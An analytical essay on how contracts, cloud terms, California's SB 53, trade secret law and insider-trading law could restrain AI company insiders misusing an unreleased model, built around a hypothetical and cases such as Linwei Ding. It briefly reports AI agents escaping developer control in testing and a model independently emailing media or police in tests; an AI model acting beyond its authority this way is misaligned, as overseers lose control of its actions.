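A cloud provider's most drastic power under its terms of service is to suspend a customer's service. Providers' acceptable-use policies forbid customers to break the law, attack other computers or violate other people's rights. Microsoft's standard terms allow it to suspend a service to the extent reasonably necessary, normally after notice, but immediately if it believes the situation requires it. Customers as large as OpenAI negotiate their own contracts, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published the suspension terms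 in theirs. AI developers set similar conditions for their own customers, and these conditions later led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

A cloud provider can suspend a customer quickly. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would stop hosting the site the next day because Parler had failed to remove posts inciting violence. Parler went offline and asked a federal court to restore the service, but the judge refused on 21 January. A regulator would probably have taken longer to act. But suspension was easier in this case because Parler was a tiny customer and Amazon could read the offending posts on the public internet.

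Private use of a cloud is much harder to observe. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but the unit had been using the system since 2022. Microsoft opened a review and on 25 September disabled some of the unit's services, seven weeks after the story was published and about three years after the system began operating. Its investigators relied on Microsoft's business records, such as how much storage the unit had bought, because the company does not read customers' content in such reviews.

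A provider hosting an AI developer would likewise see how many chips a job uses and how much data moves in and out, but it would not normally know what the model can do or what anyone asks it. The April 2026 amendment could reduce what Microsoft sees. If OpenAI spreads its work over several clouds, each provider sees only part of it, and a suspension by one of them does less damage. The amendment also makes OpenAI less dependent on a single supplier, which may be good for competition, but cloud contracts probably restrained OpenAI's insiders more when one company ran all the computers.

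### A model hidden from the investor

Suppose the four executives work at OpenAI, and in January their team finishes a model far stronger than anything on sale. They tell Microsoft that the project failed, then use the model to trade for their own accounts.

OpenAI has probably breached its licence agreement. The October 2025 terms gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's research, meaning its confidential methods, through 2030 or until the expert panel verified AGI, whichever came first. According to OpenAI's summary, this research includes "models intended for internal deployment or research only". The executives therefore cannot withhold the model from Microsoft merely by deciding never to release it. The same terms do not count the model's weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model, as research, but Microsoft has separate rights to those.

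It is unclear whether Microsoft's licence still covers OpenAI's research. The April 2026 announcement lists only "models and products". An amendment normally leaves the terms it does not mention in force, but only the full contract could settle the question. Microsoft would also have to show that OpenAI had a duty to tell it about new models without being asked, or that it had asked and received a false answer, and it is uncertain whether it could show either.

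The other contract terms are weaker restraints. The executives probably do not need an investor's consent to keep the model inside OpenAI, though they might need it to move the model to a company of their own. Microsoft's 20% share applies to OpenAI's revenue, so it would not cover profits in the executives' private accounts. OpenAI's exclusivity promise has ended, so it no longer prevents OpenAI from selling the model through another cloud.

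Microsoft's contract claim would be against OpenAI, because the executives did not sign the agreement on their own behalf. A court could order OpenAI to disclose the model or pay damages. Contract damages normally cover what the victim lost, however much the other side gained. If the trades made $2 billion and Microsoft could prove only $200 million in losses from getting the model late, the penalty F would be a tenth of the gain G, and OpenAI would pay it. OpenAI could then sue the executives for disloyalty. Microsoft could recover damages directly from the executives if it proved that they had deliberately lied to it, because people are personally liable for fraud they commit.

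Microsoft could not begin enforcing its contracts until it discovered the breach. Commercial contracts commonly give the party in breach about 30 days to correct it, and many require senior managers to negotiate before anyone sues. A court can issue a temporary order within days or weeks if the harm is urgent. When Twitter sued Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the Delaware court scheduled a trial for October, which is exceptionally fast. An ordinary contract dispute between large companies often takes a year or more. If Microsoft discovered the model in July, the executives would already have been trading for six months, and a final judgment might come two years after that.

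Microsoft might notice a large computing job that matched no product it knew of, but OpenAI runs many experiments that never become products. Microsoft is more likely to hear of the model from someone who worked on it. That person would have to break the confidentiality agreement that AI companies usually require their employees to sign.

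## California's SB 53: legal protection for employees who report

Whistleblower law lets employees report certain matters to certain people even if their confidentiality agreements forbid it, and gives them a claim against an employer that punishes them for reporting. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives these protections to some employees of AI developers.

An employee is often the first person who can reveal a secret scheme, because the evidence is inside the company. If the four executives traded with an unreleased model, their broker would see only ordinary orders, but an engineer who runs the model's servers might see four accounts using a version without safeguards every night. State investigators can demand records, but only once they know something happened, and companies can resist. In the November 2026 lawsuit, the California Attorney General complained that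 OpenAI had answered subpoenas about its escaped agents with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, putting at risk shares he had already earned. The shares were worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Vox published the terms that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within a week, OpenAI began releasing former employees from the promise.

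In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about such agreements. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. A month later, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate whether the company's agreements discouraged reports to officials. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids agreements that impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, even if the company never enforces them. Sayidali and colleagues note that one company paid $18 million under this rule.

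Press coverage changed OpenAI's terms within days. California's legislature took until September 2025 to pass a law for AI employees.

### Who may report, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

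SB 53's own whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include theft of model weights that causes injury or property loss, and loss of control that injures someone. A safety researcher would probably qualify and a security engineer might, but an accountant who noticed odd payments would not. Late amendments to the bill removed protection for contractors, according to a California Assembly analysis. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised the late changes for narrowing eligibility.

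A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

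The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. The employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, but journalists are not among the listed recipients.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's investigation. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. That exception would help an engineer who reported the four executives, provided the executives did not control the staff running the channel.

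A developer may not punish a covered employee for a protected report, or make a contract that prevents such a report. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Before the case is over, a judge can order the developer to stop retaliating, and an appeal does not suspend that order. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

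### The duty to report on internal models

Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These requirements partly fill the disclosure gap Forethought's researchers described. But the summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and only officials who need the information may read them.

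*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. The state's power to punish a false claim is limited. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the transparency rules, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million. If a scheme brought in $100 million, such a fine would hardly matter, so the law's main effect would be to expose the scheme.

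### The first eleven months

The number of employees who have used SB 53 is not public. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about their reports each year, beginning in 2027. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy organisation ARI (2026), the groups that signed it mentioned "multiple whistleblower accounts" from that summer but did not link them to SB 53.

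In the month the law took effect, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accused the executive of discriminating against a male employee, which the executive denies. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to show how hard retaliation is to prove. SB 53 might not have applied, since a product can endanger children without posing a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

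The Midas Project, an outside watchdog organisation, made the best-documented accusation that a company had broken SB 53. In its framework of May 2026, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project found no tiers for the models released since then and alleged at least three violations. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older framework of its own, which has no loss-of-control category. The Midas Project could make its case without an informant because OpenAI had published both the promise and the model reports. No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December.

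The attack on Hugging Face showed how high the law's thresholds are. On 10 August, a state emergency official, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI later admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California's lawsuit of 16 November is based partly on unfair-competition law, which lets the state base a claim on breaches of other statutes, so the state could still use SB 53 in the case.

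### A scheme with no catastrophe

Suppose a safety engineer discovers that the four executives are using an unreleased model to trade for themselves and to plan political campaigns. Nobody is in physical danger, and it is unclear whether the executives have committed a crime. The engineer wants to tell the attorney general.

The engineer could hardly call this a catastrophic risk. Humans are directing the model, and a fall in share value is not property damage under SB 53, so even billions in losses to other investors might not qualify. But the engineer may also report violations of the transparency rules, one of which requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use and the security of unreleased weights against insiders. If the company had promised to keep safeguards on every internal model until testing was complete,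 and the executives had removed them, the report would probably be protected. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this when they describe SB 53 as protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. This protection is fragile, however, because the company decides what to promise.

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, offers better protection. It covers all employees, including the accountant, and SB 53 leaves it in place. An employee who has reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a federal or state statute, or a federal, state or local regulation, may report it to a government agency or a superior. The engineer therefore does not have to prove a crime. Using the company's computers for private gain without permission might violate California's theft or computer-crime laws, and unreported campaign work might violate election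 law. If the board had approved the private use, though, the engineer would have trouble naming a broken law. A breach of fiduciary duty alone might not be enough, because much of that duty comes from court decisions rather than statutes.

Federal securities law would help if the trades themselves looked illegal, for instance because the executives had used confidential information about a coming product. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC, including employees of private companies, and entitles them to double back pay if their employer retaliates. The SEC also pays informants 10% to 30% of what the government collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The engineer would have to go to the SEC, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation does not protect someone who reports only inside the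 company. If the model had only analysed public data better than other traders could, there might be no violation to report.

The engineer's protection therefore depends mostly on the general statute, and it weakens as the executives' conduct comes closer to being legal.

### Taking trade secrets to an official

To explain the scheme, the engineer might have to describe parts of the model that the company treats as trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also lets them include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that does not may lose the right to extra damages and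 legal fees if it sues the employee under the Act.

The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. It also may not prevent a lawsuit. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), an employee claimed the immunity after taking company documents and giving them to a lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the employer's suit at that early stage because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or how the employee meant to use them. The engineer would be safer describing the scheme than copying the model's weights as evidence, because the copying could itself be a crime.

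### Other protections and federal override

The main alternatives protect more people than SB 53 does:

| | Who has protection | What they may report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for serious safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the transparency rules | In force |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers | Not enacted |
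| New York's general labour law | Current and former employees and individual contractors | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | In force |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others | Breaches of the EU's AI Act and of EU law in other listed fields | In force, and extended to the AI Act in August 2026 |

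The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would address the complaint in the 2024 letter, because it covers dangers to public safety, public health or national security even when they involve no breach of law. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to a federal court if no decision came within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive them. In the hard case, the bill would protect an employee who reported illegal trading, since it covers any breach of federal law committed while using AI.

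The bill has been in committee since May 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In June 2026 its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues praise both texts but want them to ban silencing agreements outright, protect unpaid outside testers and expressly forbid companies from taking back shares in retaliation. The last change would address the threat Kokotajlo faced.

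New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has rules on safety frameworks and incident reports similar to SB 53's. Legislators dropped a whistleblower section from an earlier draft, so employees in New York rely on the state's general labour law, which already covers reports of dangers that are not illegal.

The EU directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to run internal reporting channels and respond to reports within three months. It also protects people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act, or if the public is in imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports online since November 2025. An engineer at a European subsidiary could use these rules, but it is less clear whether they would stop a California employer from dismissing someone in San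 Francisco.

Congress could still override SB 53. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft that would have displaced state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. But in December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described three federal proposals that would not override stronger state laws. Congress has passed none of the three. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so an agency and a company could set aside part of the law without a vote in Congress.

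### When fewer people can report

All these laws depend on someone noticing the scheme. Suppose n employees know about it, and each would report it with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports is

p = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If 40 people know about a problem and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is about 87%. If AI systems take over the work of 36 of them, that chance falls to about 19%. A whistleblower law that doubled the remaining four people's willingness to report would raise it only to 34%. These figures are illustrative, because real colleagues influence one another, but stronger protection for the few who remain may not make up for the loss of the other witnesses.

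An AI system might report wrongdoing itself. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the media or law enforcement when it found serious wrongdoing in tests that gave it the tools to do so and instructions to take initiative. But a model can misread the evidence and accuse innocent people, and the four executives could choose a version that would not report them. Tamper-resistant records of who uses internal models, open to outside auditors, would be harder for the executives to control. SB 53 does not require such records. It does require summaries of internal risk, but the companies write those themselves.

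## The Linwei Ding case: trade secret and computer crime law

SB 53 protects some employees who tell officials what their company is doing, but an employee who takes the company's technology for private gain is subject to trade secret and computer crime law. The best-documented AI case concerns Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied thousands of pages about the company's AI supercomputers. A jury convicted Ding of theft and economic espionage, but the judge threw out the espionage convictions and sentenced him to just under a year.

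### From the first copy to the sentence

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about Google's chips and the systems that link thousands of them together. His employment agreement allowed him to use such information only for Google's benefit.

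On 21 May 2022, Ding began uploading files to a personal cloud account. A few weeks later, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer. By the following spring he had uploaded 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages. He then founded his own start-up, Zhisuan, and in November 2023, while Google knew nothing about either company, he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing with a promise to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

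Google's systems logged file transfers throughout this period. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed a new batch of 66 files and questioned Ding by video call. He said he was not looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential material. The Wire China reported from the trial that the investigator then closed the case. Google's investigators searched the older logs only after the company received a tip about the Beijing pitch on 29 December. They found the first uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

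The courts took much longer than the FBI. A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft, and a second indictment in February 2025 raised the total to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. A jury convicted him on all 14 on 29 January 2026. Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage counts on 20 August and sentenced him on 1 September, more than four years after the first upload. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

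On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, the Beijing investment firm that had agreed to take a 7% stake in Zhisuan. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of equity or bonds from the five entities, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions statute covers foreigners who benefit from a significant theft as well as those who commit it, so the government could act against MiraclePlus without convicting it of a crime.

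### Why the espionage convictions failed

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created both crimes in Ding's case. To prove theft, prosecutors must show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly took, copied or kept it without authorisation. They must also show that the defendant meant the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. They do not have to show that the defendant sold or used the secret. At Ding's trial, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them.

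For economic espionage, prosecutors must instead prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls, or its agent. The maximum sentence is 15 years per count, rather than 10. Before the trial, Ding argued that the charge made no sense because no government had sponsored the theft. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria disagreed because the statute does not require government involvement.

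Prosecutors therefore only had to prove Ding's state of mind, but they had to prove it for the time of the theft, and their best evidence concerned later events. Ding finished the uploads in the spring of 2023. That autumn he met a state-owned company in Shanghai and officials in Chongqing, and at the end of the year he applied to a government talent programme. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intent during the theft from these dealings, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors replied that he could have planned from the start to work with Chinese state bodies.

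Ding had also downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when his contacts with state bodies were well established. But Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reported in May that Chhabria doubted that moving already stolen files was a second theft. Prosecutors had not clearly argued at trial that it was.

The theft convictions survived because they required a different intent from the espionage charges. In an order of 29 June, Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Trade secret law could punish Ding's disloyalty to Google quite easily. The espionage offence is a poor fit for someone who copies a valuable file first and looks for a buyer later.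 Delivering the file to a foreign government could still be a new offence, because the statute also covers passing secrets on.

### How much the theft cost Ding

Ding received one year in prison minus a day, two years of supervised release and an order to pay Google nearly $190,000 (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Press reports put his fine at either $2,500 or $25,000. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google lost nothing and citing Judge Chhabria's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product (MLex, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*). Chhabria had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

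Other thieves have received longer sentences. The US Department of Justice announced that an engineer who took files on missile-detection technology got 46 months for a single count. Peter Williams, a general manager at a US defence contractor, got 87 months for selling his employer's hacking tools to a Russian broker and had to forfeit $1.3 million, according to the department's *Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months for Selling Stolen Trade Secrets*.

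Under federal guidelines, the sentence for theft depends heavily on the loss the thief caused or intended, and judges may use the cost of developing a secret to estimate that loss. Someone who stole a model that cost a billion dollars to train could therefore face a much longer sentence than Ding did. But a president can cancel even a long sentence. Anthony Levandowski, who had helped lead Google's self-driving car project, received 18 months in August 2020 for trade secret theft. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it.

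### Employees with valid access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law, makes it a crime to get information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It fills some gaps in trade secret law, because prosecutors need not prove that the information was secret or that anyone would benefit from it. A basic offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for private financial gain. Victims can sue if they lost at least $5,000.

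The indictment against Ding does not mention the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, probably because of the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, people exceed their access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. Opening a file they are allowed to open is not a crime under the Act, even if they do it for an improper reason.

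The majority worried that if breaking an employer's rules about purpose were enough to violate the Act, an employee who read the news on an office computer could be a criminal. But the ruling leaves a large gap in an AI developer's protection. An engineer whose job includes handling a model's weights probably does not violate the Act by accessing them, even with the intent to steal them. Logging in with a colleague's password to reach the weights probably would be a violation. The Court did not decide whether a written policy can make access unauthorized or whether only a technical barrier can.

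California's computer crime law is broader than the federal one. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the state law applies to people who have valid access but take or use data without permission. A state prosecutor could therefore charge an engineer whom the federal law does not cover.

An employee can also collect secrets by recording conversations. In October 2026, federal prosecutors arrested and charged a former OpenAI engineer, alleging that the engineer hid a recorder in an executive conference room to capture discussions of the company's technology (Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). Trade secret law protects spoken information as well as files.

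### Suing the new employer

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court without waiting for prosecutors. The owner can sue the employee and any company that acquires the secret when it knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly.

In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and accused Li of copying confidential files. Within about a week, Judge Rita Lin ordered Li to hand over devices and online accounts, and temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. In September, xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that several departing employees had taken secrets there, including source code for xAI's chatbot Grok.

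Lin dismissed the first version of xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 and the whole case on 15 June, without permission to try again. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that Li disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Hiring someone who has copied files is not enough to make the new employer liable.

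This rule protects workers who change jobs and companies that hire them in good faith. But it also requires the owner to have some evidence of what happened inside a rival before a court will order the rival to open its records. Google's self-driving car company, Waymo, had such evidence when it sued Uber in 2017, because a supplier had accidentally copied Waymo into an email showing an Uber circuit board that resembled its own design. The case went to trial, and Uber settled within days for shares worth about $245 million.

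Courts also cannot make former employees forget what they learned. In August 2022, the head of Rongshu asked Ding whether he could tell its engineers about Google's internal library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. He was only partly right. A trade secret remains protected even if someone memorises it, but general skills belong to the employee, and the 2016 Act forbids courts to bar people from a job merely because of what they know.

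### Recovering stolen model weights

A developer can protect model weights as a trade secret if it restricts access to them and takes other reasonable precautions. Losing weights is more dangerous than losing the documents Ding took. Those documents described how to build a supercomputer, and Zhisuan would still have needed engineers, money and thousands of chips to use them. A thief with the weights of a finished model needs only enough hardware to run it, and could start using it within hours.

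The owner would first ask a court for a temporary restraining order barring anyone involved from using, copying or passing on the file. A federal judge can issue one the same day without hearing the other side, and it usually lasts up to 14 days. In extraordinary circumstances, the 2016 Act also lets a judge send law enforcement officers to seize the stolen material without warning. The owner must show that an ordinary order would not work because the holder would probably evade it, and must say, as far as reasonably possible, where the material is. A hearing follows within seven days. Courts have granted few of these seizures.

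How much either order can achieve depends on where the copy has gone:

| Where the weights are | What a US court can do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| On the employee's own devices | Order their return or seize them | Copies that nobody knows about |
| In a US cloud account | Order the account holder to stop using them and preserve the evidence | Downloads made before the order |
| At a US competitor | Forbid their use, order deletion and award damages | What the competitor's staff have learned |
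| With a company abroad | Issue an order, and enforce it against any US assets | Continued use abroad |
| On the public internet | Perhaps order particular websites to remove them | The loss of secrecy |

Model weights posted on the public internet are practically impossible to recover. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. People who download a leaked file without knowing it was stolen have not broken trade secret law, and the law stops protecting the contents as a trade secret once they are generally known.

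Large models are expensive to run, so a thief may have to rent chips, and an American cloud provider can cut off service. A thief with a data centre overseas is much harder to stop, although export rules may forbid sending the weights there. Prosecutors also struggle with foreign defendants. In July 2026 they dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against the Chinese state-owned Pangang Group, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reported.

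Damages may deter a thief who stays within reach of the courts. The 2016 Act lets the owner recover its losses and any of the thief's profits not already counted in those losses, and a court can add up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. If the owner's only claim is to the thief's gain G, the penalty F can reach 3G, and at that maximum the condition p × q × F > G holds whenever p × q exceeds one third. This is a stronger deterrent than the law on corporate opportunities, but the thief must still have the money when the court gives judgment.

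### When the company's own leaders misuse the model

Trade secret law protects the owner of the secret, and the owner of a model is normally the company that made it. Google was the victim of Ding's theft, so it had good reason to search its logs, and it gave the results to the FBI within days. Enforcement depends heavily on this kind of cooperation because, although prosecutors can bring charges without the owner's consent, the owner holds most of the evidence that a secret existed and that someone took it.

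The four executives could keep the weights on the company's computers and use only the model's answers. Federal computer crime law would probably not apply, since they have valid access and may even decide who else gets it. A theft charge is possible if they secretly ran the model for their own accounts, because they would be using the company's secret without authorisation. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the executives knew this would injure the company. If the board had approved the use or given the executives a licence, it would hardly be unauthorised. If the profits went to the company, there would be no trade secret theft, because the benefit would go to the secret's owner.

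The civil law has the same weakness, because only the owner can sue under the 2016 Act. If the executives control the company, a shareholder would have to sue on its behalf, as they would for a breach of fiduciary duty.

Seniority does not by itself protect someone who steals trade secrets. Williams was a general manager, which probably made the theft easier, but he sold his employer's secrets to an outsider, and the employer was clearly a victim. The law would work much the same way against an executive who left an AI developer and took its weights to start a rival, if the people still running the developer objected.

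Trade secret law helps the executives keep others from learning about the model. They can have the company sue an engineer who takes the weights to a competitor, though the whistleblower immunity still applies. If they want to profit from the model's predictions on a financial market, trading law is the law most likely to stop them.

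## The Google engineer's Polymarket bets: insider trading and market manipulation law

In the United States, insider trading law punishes people who trade on confidential information when they owe someone a duty not to use it. It does not forbid people to trade just because they know more than other traders. The law would therefore treat the four executives' confidential information, such as the date of their model's release, very differently from their other advantage, a model that might predict prices better than anyone else can.

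In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with using Google's private search data to win about $1.2 million on the prediction market Polymarket. It was the first such charge against an employee of a public company, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026).

### From the bets to the motion to dismiss

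Polymarket's customers buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of five cents therefore implies a chance of about 5%. In late 2025, Polymarket offered contracts on who would top Google's annual list of the most-searched people.

The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that Spagnuolo looked up the results in an internal tool with a red "Google Confidential" banner. Under the name AlphaRaccoon, he then risked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December. Michigan Public (2026) reported that he bet nearly $1 million that Bianca Censori, Kanye West's wife, would not top Google's list, and more than $600,000 against Pope Leo XIV. He also backed the singer D4vd, whom the market gave almost no chance. D4vd topped the list Google published on 4 December.

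Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, so anyone could see how much AlphaRaccoon had won. *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that people were already asking that same month whether the account belonged to a Google insider. According to the charging documents, Spagnuolo moved the winnings out of his cryptocurrency wallet and then removed the name from the account (OPB, *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, 2026). Polymarket says it referred the case to the authorities (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Google cooperated with the investigation. The FBI arrested Spagnuolo in New York on 27 May 2026, less than six months after the last bet.

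Google said the tool was available to all employees, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). Under the Supreme Court's *Van Buren* ruling, Spagnuolo therefore probably broke no federal computer crime law by opening it. Prosecutors instead charged him with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, also sued him, seeking civil penalties, restitution and a trading ban, according to The Block's *US charges Google engineer with using internal search data*.

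On 2 September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. They did not flatly deny that he had used internal information, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They mainly argue that he was gambling. The commodities fraud charge requires a "swap", a category of financial contract that includes those whose payments depend on an event with a potential economic consequence. The lawyers say that if a bet on a search ranking is a swap, so is a charity raffle.

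They also argue that US law does not apply to an Italian in Zurich who bets on a platform run by a Panamanian entity. Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin point out in *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* that Congress expressly extended the swap rules to activities abroad with a direct and significant connection to US commerce. This defence therefore also depends partly on whether the bets were swaps.

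Finally, the lawyers argue that the search data had no commercial value to Google. This matters for wire fraud, which requires taking money or property. In 2025 the federal appeals court for New York overturned the conviction of a manager at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had bought items before the company featured them on its home page. The court held that confidential business information is property only if it has commercial value to the company.

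No ruling on Spagnuolo's motion is publicly known, but a related case is further along. Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, allegedly won more than $400,000 by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, before a raid he had helped plan. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. At a hearing in October, his lawyers said Maduro's fall had no direct economic outcome, and Judge Margaret Garnett asked them to consider Venezuela's oil wealth (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). Garnett later refused to dismiss the case and left the swap question for trial, where the answer could decide three of the five charges. Jury selection began on 7 December, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026).

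A verdict against Van Dyke would not settle Spagnuolo's case. Prosecutors call the Maduro contracts in Van Dyke's case "inherently economic" (Tupikova, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*, 2026). That is harder to say of a singer's place in a search ranking, which is at issue in Spagnuolo's. Three federal appeals courts have already disagreed about how to classify sports bets (Giovanetto, *Where The 3 Prediction Market Appellate Rulings Diverge*).

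### The duty a trader must breach

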